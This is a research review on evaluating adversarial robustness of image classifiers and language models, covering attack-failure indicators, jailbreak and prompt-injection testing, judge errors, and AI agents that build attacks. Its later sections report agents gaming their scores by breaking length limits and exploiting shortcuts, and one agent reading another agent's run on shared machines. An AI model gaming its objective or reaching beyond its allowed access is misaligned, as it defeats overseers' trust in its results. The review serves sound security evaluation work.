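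A transfer attack that beats the white-box attack is strong evidence that the white-box attack is broken, but a failed transfer is much weaker evidence that it works. When Pintor and colleagues transferred images from both versions of APGD to the JPEG defence, accuracy stayed at 51% and 70%, but an adapted attack then reduced it to 1%.

### What it means if no alarm goes off

Pintor and colleagues state plainly that silence shows only that the known faults are absent. A stronger attack may still succeed.

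Some gaps are easy to identify. The check for unavailable gradients detects a gradient of zero but not one that is wrong, such as those produced by faulty code for diffusion purifiers. A finite-difference test can catch these. The evaluator moves the input a tiny distance η forwards and backwards along a random direction v and compares the measured slope,

(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

with the slope that the gradient predicts. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for image classifiers, reports this test with ten directions per image and three values of η. The typical mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01, while the median size of the gradient was 1.67. That is good evidence that the gradients were correct near the original images, but it doesn't show that an attack following them would avoid getting stuck.

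The same check also examines the gradient only at the starting point, so it misses a gradient that vanishes later in the run. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tracks the gradient's size at every step, which would reveal this. The paper tracks it to tell whether an attack is struggling because the gradient keeps changing direction or because its size is changing.

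*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes another fault, imbalanced gradients, in which one part of the loss dominates the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction. It reports that an attack designed to correct this beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. None of the six alarms checks for this fault directly, and an attack that has it could run smoothly and converge to a poor result.

### Later use of the indicators

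Earlier studies disagreed on whether networks with far more parameters than they need are easier or harder to attack, and failed attacks could have explained the disagreement. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the indicators to help settle the question. Gupta, who works with several of the indicators' inventors, and colleagues trained three kinds of network in ten sizes each and attacked them with PGD on 1,000 test images. The larger networks were more robust. None of the six indicators flagged a failed attack, and AutoAttack showed the same trend.

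The paper uses the indicators the right way, alongside a different set of attacks, but it is not an independent test of them because five of its authors also wrote *Indicators of Attack Failure*. An independent team would also need to apply the indicators to evaluations whose flaws nobody yet knows, to measure how often they miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

Pintor and colleagues have published the code for their indicators, and other tools contain related checks. AutoAttack warns the user if a model is random or has zero gradients, and Pintor and colleagues say their work inspired these warnings. *Auto-ART*, an open-source testing program, screens a model for misleading gradients before it runs any attack that needs a lot of computation. It uses other signals, including how close an attack has come to a point where no small allowed step would improve it. Talluri reports that 92% of the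 cases flagged by the screening did have misleading gradients, but he chose the threshold on the same 12 cases, so the rate on new models may well be lower.

The same kind of debugging applies to tests of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that in one suite of such tests, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent. The software inserted the hidden instructions only if a text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it ran the test without them, gave no error message, and still counted the run as an attack.

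The suite also recorded false successes because it counted any use of a tool on the attacker's list as a success, even if the legitimate task required that tool. Checking the logs to see whether the attack was delivered and exactly what the agent did would have exposed both faults.

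## Evaluating language models with fixed prompts, adaptive search and human testers

Evaluators test language models mainly against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets around the model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page and so makes the model do something its user didn't ask for.

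Both kinds of test usually report an attack success rate. For jailbreaks, this is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. For injections, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of attacked runs in which an AI agent completes the attacker's task. It also reports how often the agent completes its user's task, with and without an attack. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but an agent that refused everything would have an injection success rate of 0% and complete none of its user's tasks.

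### Why text is harder to test than images

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move from image classifiers to language models has made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes and the perturbation stays within a limit such as 8/255. Anyone can check both conditions, but neither applies to a jailbreak.

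Harmful content has no formal definition. Early studies searched a model's response for set phrases, while most studies now use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether the response is harmful. Judges make mistakes, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. People without the relevant expertise also struggle to judge, for example, whether instructions for a weapon would work.

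Jailbreak inputs have no natural limit either. Image attacks need one because the right answer depends on the image, and a model that answers "dog" after the attacker replaces a cat with a dog is correct. A harmful response is wrong whatever the input was, so a jailbreaker may write anything at any length. Evaluators therefore have no perturbation limit ε and no robustness curve. They also have no agreed rule for excluding trivial attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker supplies.

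The search itself is harder for text than for images because text is discrete. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another, and the gradient poorly predicts which swap will help. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible 20-token strings.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the standard gradient attack on language models. As Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second*, it takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise a string of only 20 tokens:

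500 × 512 = 256,000 queries

That is about 26 times the maximum number of queries AutoAttack uses on one image, and each query goes through a much larger model. Attacking 200 harmful requests separately would take 51 million queries. Even with this much computation, Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

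Rando and colleagues conclude that the strongest attacks now often come from human experts, which makes the worst case hard to measure. Building defences is also harder because proofs of robustness for images depend on a bounded perturbation. Many important models run on their owners' servers and change without notice, so outsiders cannot repeat a test on the same version.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model must simply never produce certain outputs, whereas a classifier must still give the right label. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see little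 improvement in the worst case and doubt that anyone can track progress without better evaluations. They would like more work on narrow, formal problems.

The argument is strongest for jailbreaks. In a prompt injection test, a program can often check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file, so the test doesn't need a judge. But the attacker is just as free to write anything as in a jailbreak.

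### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many developers test their defences on a fixed list of prompts that worked against earlier models. Others run a general-purpose attack with little computation. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had previously broken image defences, attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each.

They used four families of attacker. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed attacks and was trained on their scores to propose better ones. The search attack kept a pool of candidate texts and had a language model rewrite the promising ones. The fourth family was people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed.

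| Defence | How it works | Threat | Best automated attack reported | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks where each text comes from | injection | search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the outside text | injection | search | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | jailbreak | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against known attacks | jailbreak | reinforcement learning | 100% |
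| StruQ | trains the model against known attacks | injection | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against known attacks | injection | search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | a separate detector screens the text | injection | search | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | a separate detector screens the text | injection | search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | injection | reinforcement learning | above 80% |
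| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | injection | search | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under the search. The MELON figure is for an attacker who knows how the defence works; without that knowledge, the search reached 76% in one test.

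Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not comparable across defences, because they tested each defence using the procedure from its original paper. The figure for Data Sentinel, for example, is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The table therefore doesn't show that PIGuard is the best of the twelve.

Attack success also depends heavily on the underlying model. The next table gives success rates on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. In each cell, the first figure is for AgentDojo's fixed attack and the second is for the adaptive search.

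| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |

On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so it could not have shown whether any defence added protection. The rates above 95% for the two prompting defences don't hold on this model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the figures for this model, but they didn't test this.

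They also conclude that the prompting defences do not make a model more robust. The results for Gemini support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75% to 47%, more than sampling error on 80 cases would explain. The search's results also vary a lot between runs, so testing whether the protection is real would take several runs.

A defence that lowers the attack rate may also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. The twelve defences also leave out an important design, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Such agents can handle only some kinds of task, but Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on the model or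 a detector to recognise an attack, but little evidence about agents whose plans can't be changed by outside text.

### Human testers and automated search

The human competition had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections one at a time, watched the agent respond, and tried again. Both people and the search attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario.

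This comparison favours the human participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it, whereas the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the evidence shows that a large group of people finds attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical expert beats the search. It also doesn't cover AI agents that design new attack methods.

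People eventually beat every challenge in the competition, even though the published success rates per submission ranged from 0% to 44%. With Spotlighting, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it. This difference is not evidence that Spotlighting made the model weaker, because the rate depends on who took part and how often they resubmitted. The prizes for the shortest successful text gave people a reason to keep submitting variants of text that already worked. For security, it is much more useful to know whether anyone succeeded and how much effort it took.

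Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers how the defence works. They advise academics who invent defences to spend time attacking them by hand and to make it easy for others to attack them too.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on different cases

In June 2026, He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive injections on seven of the twelve defences above. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases was too expensive.

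On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 percentage points.

The direction agrees with the earlier results, but the size of the gap is uncertain. He and colleagues describe the 40 cases as a "vulnerable subset", so the adaptive attacks may have had easier targets. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have removed this doubt with little extra work. Sampling error is also large. With 40 cases, a single defence with a measured rate of about 42% has a 95% margin of error of 15 points. Choosing the highest of several noisy rates also tends to inflate the result, especially when there are few cases.

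Small test sets also make the results imprecise when a defence appears to work well. RETA, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. They report that all six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. With 40 cases per attack, those averages are 7 and 9 successes out of 240 runs per model. The runs reuse the same 40 cases, so they contain less information than 240 separate cases would.

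If an attack works on 7% of all such cases, the chance that it fails on all of 40 random cases is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%. An observed success rate of zero would therefore be compatible with a true rate of several per cent, which matters if an attacker can try thousands of times. RETA's results are promising, but only its inventors have reported them, and many image defences looked just as good before others tested them.

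### How judge errors change the rate

For jailbreaks, a success rate also depends on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. One was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges.

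Precision is the share of responses flagged by the judge that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. Gao's figures imply that people found about 270 of the 596 responses harmful, or 45%. The last column shows the rate that an evaluator relying on each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
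| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore make a model look very unsafe or nearly safe. Gao used simple instructions and didn't tune them, so the general-purpose models might do better with different wording, and larger models might also do better.

To see how such errors affect a comparison, write p for the true success rate, r for the judge's recall and f for the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then

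reported rate = r · p + f · (1 − p)

The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless responses, so f is 16%. Suppose a new defence lowers the true success rate from 45% to 2%. The classifier would report

0.974 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.98 = 0.176

or about 18%. Even a perfect defence would appear to fail 16% of the time.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the original responses, where 53% × 0.835 gives 44%, close to the true 45%. For the new defence it gives 15%, more than seven times the true 2%. Precision depends on how common harmful responses are, and here it has dropped to 11%, because most of what the classifier flags is now harmless. Solving the formula for p works better:

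p = (reported rate − f) / (r − f) = (0.176 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16) ≈ 0.02

This correction still assumes that r and f are the same for the new defence as for the responses that people labelled. If f were really 14%, the corrected rate would be about 4% instead of 2%. Evaluators therefore need people to label at least a sample of responses for each new attack or defence.

There is good evidence that judges' error rates change. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had called harmful. The responses came from four models under five kinds of attack, and people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. Four other judges did little better than guessing when the team tested them on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless. The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time in one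 setting, compared with 90% in Gao's test.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because every response that Schwinn and colleagues used had already triggered one judge. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Their results show that judges do badly on doubtful cases, but not that judges do no better than chance on everything a model writes. Still, the flagged responses are the ones counted as successes, so errors on them directly affect the reported success rate.

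Using several judges doesn't reliably prevent wrong verdicts. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. An attack can also exploit the judge. In Gao's test, adding harmless text around a harmful response changed the verdict of the general-purpose judges in 57% to 100% of cases, though two of those three rates are based on only 16 and 47 responses. The added text changed the trained classifier's verdict in 3.4% of cases, but a gradient attack on the classifier changed it in 21 of 30.

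Automated attackers may find such weaknesses without anyone intending it. Nasr and colleagues saw their reinforcement learning attack raise its score in ways that revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Repeated attempts and rates that don't match

Some attacks send the model the same request many times with small random changes, and count as successful if the judge flags any response. Making more attempts raises both the chance that the model fails and the chance that the judge flags a response by mistake.

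Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The evaluator would report that the attack broke this perfectly safe model on 63% of requests. Schwinn and colleagues studied one such attack, Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. They advise evaluators to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, though having people read the responses is safer still.

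Repeated attempts also change what the success rate measures, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Their example of a mismatch is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Published jailbreak comparisons often contain similar mismatches.

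The effect can be large. In an invented example, model A always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80, while model B has a 20% chance of answering each request every time it is asked.

| | One attempt per request | Ten attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% |

Testing A with ten attempts and B with one would make them appear equally safe. The number of attempts also matters when evaluating a single model. A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. On 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising it hardly changed the average success rate for one attempt, except at the highest values, but made the success rates of individual prompts vary much more. An evaluator who reports only the one-attempt average would miss this change, which matters when attackers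 can retry a prompt.

A published rate should therefore come with the number of attempts per request, the temperature, the judge and its measured error rates, and the number of requests. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a drop from 40% to 20% means the model is safer or was measured differently.

### How much computation should the attacker get?

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it delays an attacker. They contrast such defences with good cryptographic systems, which would take more computation to break than any current technology can supply. A defence that fails after 24 hours of computation on a group of graphics processors offers no security in that sense.

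Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that results should include the resources an attack requires. Real attackers have limited resources, and a defence that makes attacks require too many may deter them even if it isn't perfect. Counting queries or steps is a poor way to measure these resources, because a step in one attack can take far more computation than a step in another.

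They estimate the arithmetic operations in a forward pass as

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, one forward pass takes 1.6 trillion operations. One step of their version of GCG tests 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which they count as three more passes, so it takes about 210 trillion operations. An attack that wraps the request in a ready-made template needs only one response. At 250 tokens, that takes 4 trillion operations, plus those used by the judge.

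Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request, and summarise each curve by the computation needed to break half the requests. The table shows results for GCG, PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request) and templates. Each cell gives the success rate within ten steps, then the number of operations, in trillions, needed to reach 50%.

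| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base version | 100%; 59 | 100%; 11 | 100%; 9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%; 20 | 99%; 16 | 99%; 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73%; 400 | 97%; 39 | 94%; 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36%; not reached | 98%; 31 | 86%; 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67%; 189 | 75%; 45 | 83%; 25 |

All three attacks succeed every time on the base version of Tulu 3, but GCG, which uses gradients, needs 6.4 times as much computation as templates to break half the requests. On the larger Qwen2.5 model, GCG needs 20 times as much computation as on the smaller one, while templates need only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the increase by using templates.

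The curves can also cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another, as with robustness curves for images. Under PAIR, the ordinary Qwen3 model is more robust than the version with extra safety training at small budgets but less robust at larger ones.

The template result is partly due to how the study counts compute. The totals include the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target. On the 0.5B model, the judge uses nearly all of the compute measured for a template attack. Including it makes the increase in compute from the small model to the large one look smaller than it would be for an attacker who can recognise a harmful answer without a judge.

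The budgets were also very small. Ten GCG steps with 128 candidates per step test 1,280 in total, or 0.5% of the standard 256,000. "Not reached" therefore means only that GCG didn't break half the requests in a very short run. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to a defence, and they acknowledge that the judge's errors limit their results.

Measuring attacks by computation also leaves out the time people spend writing prompts by hand, so the most successful attackers in the competition don't appear on this scale. It doesn't account for reuse either, since an attacker may run a search once and use the result again. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on a model with 0.5 billion parameters worked on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion, without any search on the larger one.

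The measured cost is an upper limit on what an attacker needs to spend, because a better attack may be cheaper. A high cost under three off-the-shelf attacks is therefore weak evidence of security, just as high accuracy under a weak image attack is. This favours Nasr and colleagues' approach for deciding whether a defence works. An evaluator who runs a strong adaptive attack with a large budget can also record how much it had spent at each success, and so use one run to test the defence and measure the cost of breaking it.

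The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues already provides a rough version of this record. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median successful search took 13 queries. With PIGuard, it took 46, and 29% of cases withstood the full 800 queries. PIGuard therefore made the typical successful attack take about three and a half times as many queries, an increase that would deter almost no one. A longer search would be worth running only on the cases that held out.

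## AI agents that write and improve the attacks

Writing a good adaptive attack requires understanding both the defence and the ways attacks fail, and few people understand both. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, and even with the later indicators of attack failure, an expert still had to design any new loss. Language models can now write and run code, so researchers have begun to measure how much of this work an AI agent can do.

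### Most defence code doesn't run

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how many published image defences an agent can break by itself. The search for defences started from nearly every paper posted to the preprint server arXiv in ten years.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 |
| A simple text classifier selects work on adversarial machine learning | about 10,000 |
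| GPT-4o selects likely defences | 1,652 |
| People keep clear defences that have public code and differ from one another | 211 |
| The code runs after a few hours of work | 46 |

The 46 papers supplied 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version.

Code for 165 of the 211 defences, or 78%, would not run, usually because it needed outdated libraries or came without instructions for installing it or training the model. Carlini and colleagues stress that they aren't accusing these papers of errors. If each attempt took three hours, trying to get the code running took about 630 hours, or 16 working weeks, before any attacks began. Anyone re-testing a random sample of published defences would face the same work, and an agent that starts with working code doesn't remove it.

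An implementation that runs may still not work properly. Of the 51 implementations, the one for a defence called DISCO classified only 8.9% of unaltered images correctly. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions, so an agent's success against one of these implementations doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contains published defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

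### Four steps to an attack

The agent receives the defence's source code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered images. Simply asking a language model for an attack program never worked, even with eight attempts per defence. When three models could correct their errors up to 30 times, they broke three defences in total.

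Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through the steps in the order a human expert would. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations got through each step with two Anthropic models.

| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Feed an image through the whole defence and get class probabilities | 15 | 31 |
| Make that calculation differentiable | 12 | 22 |
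| Take a single useful gradient step | 8 | 13 |
| Extend it to an attack with many steps, such as PGD | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 implementations, and in 20 of those it never got the defence into a usable form. The counts for the first three steps involve some judgement. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

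The agents failed on obfuscated gradients too. One agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixels, which was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. When the gradient pointed in a poor direction, the agents never found the right repair. Earlier researchers had said this kind of repair was hard to automate.

### Exercises and real code

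Carlini and colleagues published a later version of the paper at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, with results for a newer model and for several agents combined.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The March version gives three different results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code: 13% in the abstract, 6 of 51 (12%) in the text, and 9 of 51 (about 18%) in a figure caption. The count by steps also ends at six, so six is probably right.

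The gap between exercises and real code can't be due to chance, but the two Sonnet models could have swapped places by chance, since they differ by only five defences out of 24 on the exercises.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. Several of the 51 defences are variants of adversarial training, which makes models more robust. TRADES, for example, classified 85.4% of unaltered images correctly, and no agent in the March version reduced its accuracy below 57.2%. The best adversarially trained networks keep more than half of their accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a perfect attacker would probably score below 100% on the real code.

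These scores are poor evidence of what current agents can do. They come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the success rate of the best single model rose from 21% to 30% in four months. Nobody appears to have published results for a model released in 2026, and the project's own table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists none.

### Where agents failed and people succeeded

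People had already re-tested some of the benchmark's defences, so their results give a rough check on what an agent's failure means. The table's second column gives the lowest accuracy any agent reached in the March version, and the third gives results from the earlier re-tests.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Best agent | Earlier human re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
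| Self-supervised cleaning | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| SODEF | 94.4% | 90.9% | 52.2% |
| Cleaning with a generative model (ADP) | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |

The benchmark's copies may use different classifiers or settings, so small differences are not meaningful. But the agents failed completely against ADP, and anyone who took their failure as evidence would have judged it almost perfectly robust.

### Agents that improve attack algorithms

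In *AutoAdvExBench*, the agent attacks one defence at a time. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), agents improve the attack algorithms. They write programs that search for jailbreaks and prompt injections, rather than writing them directly. Like GCG, these programs use the gradients of an open language model.

Each agent starts with the code and results of 33 published methods. It then repeats a short cycle:

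1. Read the code and results of the methods tried so far.
2. Propose a new variant and write the program.
3. Run it on a set of training targets with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Study the result, and add the new method to the library.

The score is a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to produce the text the attacker wants, so lower is better. The budget counts arithmetic operations, so a method can't improve its score by running longer. After the search, Panfilov and colleagues test the methods on targets the agent never saw.

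The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its methods on a single harmful request. On 40 other requests, the best methods from two separate searches bypassed the filter 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published method.

With 40 requests, the margins of error are 12 to 15 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Panfilov and colleagues chose the winner of each search by its success on those same 40 requests, which slightly inflates its measured success rate. They describe automatically tuning the published methods only for their second experiment, so some of the advantage here may come from better settings.

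The figures have also changed between versions. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agent and at most 10% for existing methods, a fourfold advantage. In the revised figures, the advantage is 1.7 times. An appendix still lists 40% for a method that is listed at 75% in the main results.

### A test on other models and another task

In the second experiment, the agent had to make models produce random sequences of ten tokens. Random text has no meaning to exploit, so the task tests only how well an algorithm searches. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 100 experiments on three models. For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues tuned 25 of the published methods with Optuna, a program that adjusts settings automatically, using 100 trials for each method.

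The table compares the agent's main method with the best earlier method for each model, tuned or untuned. The figures are average losses on unseen targets.

| Model | Used in the search? | Best earlier method | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | yes | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | yes | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | no | 2.01 | 0.77 |

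This is a hard comparison for the agent, because no single earlier method did best on all five models. On average, the agent's method scored 1.85, better than the 2.51 of the best single earlier method. But it clearly lost on Llama-2-7B, one of the models the agent had worked with, so an evaluator who replaced the older attacks with the new one would get a weaker test of that model.

Panfilov and colleagues then used the methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text. The goal was to make it print "Hacked". The best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82%. This is the strongest result in the paper because neither the model nor the task was used in the search.

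It still covers only one harmless target word and an attacker who can read the model's parameters. The attack also supplied tokens directly. Some of the sequences may turn into different tokens when typed as text, so an attacker who can send only text might succeed less often.

### How much the agents depended on earlier work

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 0.12 when it started with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 with GCG alone. Both agents had internet access in the GCG-only test, and Claude found another published method online, but this didn't make up for the missing library.

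The choice of agent also mattered. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude on unseen targets, while GLM-5.1 did worse than the best tuned earlier method. Kimi and Claude independently combined the same two published methods, with different settings.

Most of the progress came from combining known methods and adjusting their settings. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm, though they think a less rigid set-up might produce one. This matters less for testing defences, since the attacks that broke thirteen defences in 2020 also used only well-known tools. Those attacks needed the right objective for each defence. In *Claudini* the researchers supplied the objective, and the agent only had to get better at reaching it.

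### Better scores without better attacks

Agents that optimise a score may raise it in ways unrelated to the task. In the first search against the safety filter, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then lengthened the attack text beyond the limit, tried many random starting points and began each run from the previous best result. The training loss fell to 0.028, compared with about 1.2 for the best legitimate version. The held-out test exposed the problem because the gain didn't carry over to unseen requests.

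Testing on held-out targets doesn't expose every shortcut. On the random-text task, GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that the input was longer than the target, so it could put the target into the starting input. This worked on every target of that kind, seen or unseen, and gave a loss of 0.04 on unseen targets, better than any other agent's result. The weakness appeared only when the method was tried on a different task, where it did worse than the tuned earlier methods on Meta-SecAlign. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison.

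GPT-5.5 also found a Claude search running on the same computers, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. So although the loop can run without people, someone has to check what the agent did before trusting the score.

### Should automated search be the minimum standard?

Panfilov and colleagues argue that automated search should be the "minimum bar for defense evaluation", and that a defence which can't withstand it has no credible claim to robustness. (The abstract that ICML lists for *Claudini* leaves this proposal out.)

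Most research groups can afford to run these agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the language model cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. A full run took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, or 20 to 45 minutes per defence if that figure covers all 75. Searches in *Claudini* needed more, each using five A100 graphics processors and an agent subscription costing $20 to $200. One GPT-5.5 search used 260 million tokens and averaged 19 minutes per experiment. At that rate, 100 experiments take about 32 hours, or at most 160 processor-hours. These figures leave out the time people spend getting the defence to run and checking the agent's work.

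Published attacks can inflate agents' scores, because the models may have seen them in training. At least five of the 14 real defences that agents broke in the March version of *AutoAdvExBench*, including k-winners-take-all and Sabre, already had published breaks. Carlini and colleagues reply that the agents scored poorly anyway, and that giving them the attack paper didn't help much. The argument from low scores gets weaker as scores rise. A cleaner test would use only defences published after the model's training data ends.

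For testing a defence, it doesn't matter whether the agent remembered an attack or invented it, as long as the attack works. But no library contains a suitable attack for a new kind of defence. Agents performed worse without the library, which suggests that they will also do worse on such defences, where evaluators most need help.

It is harder to know what to conclude when the agent fails. *CoDeL*, a 2026 paper on a defence for AI agents, reports that an automated adaptive attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 18.9% of the time. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, and the *Claudini* methods 100%. The tasks, the attackers' access and possibly the model sizes differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks. They do show that a defence can resist one automated attacker most of the time and still fail completely against another.

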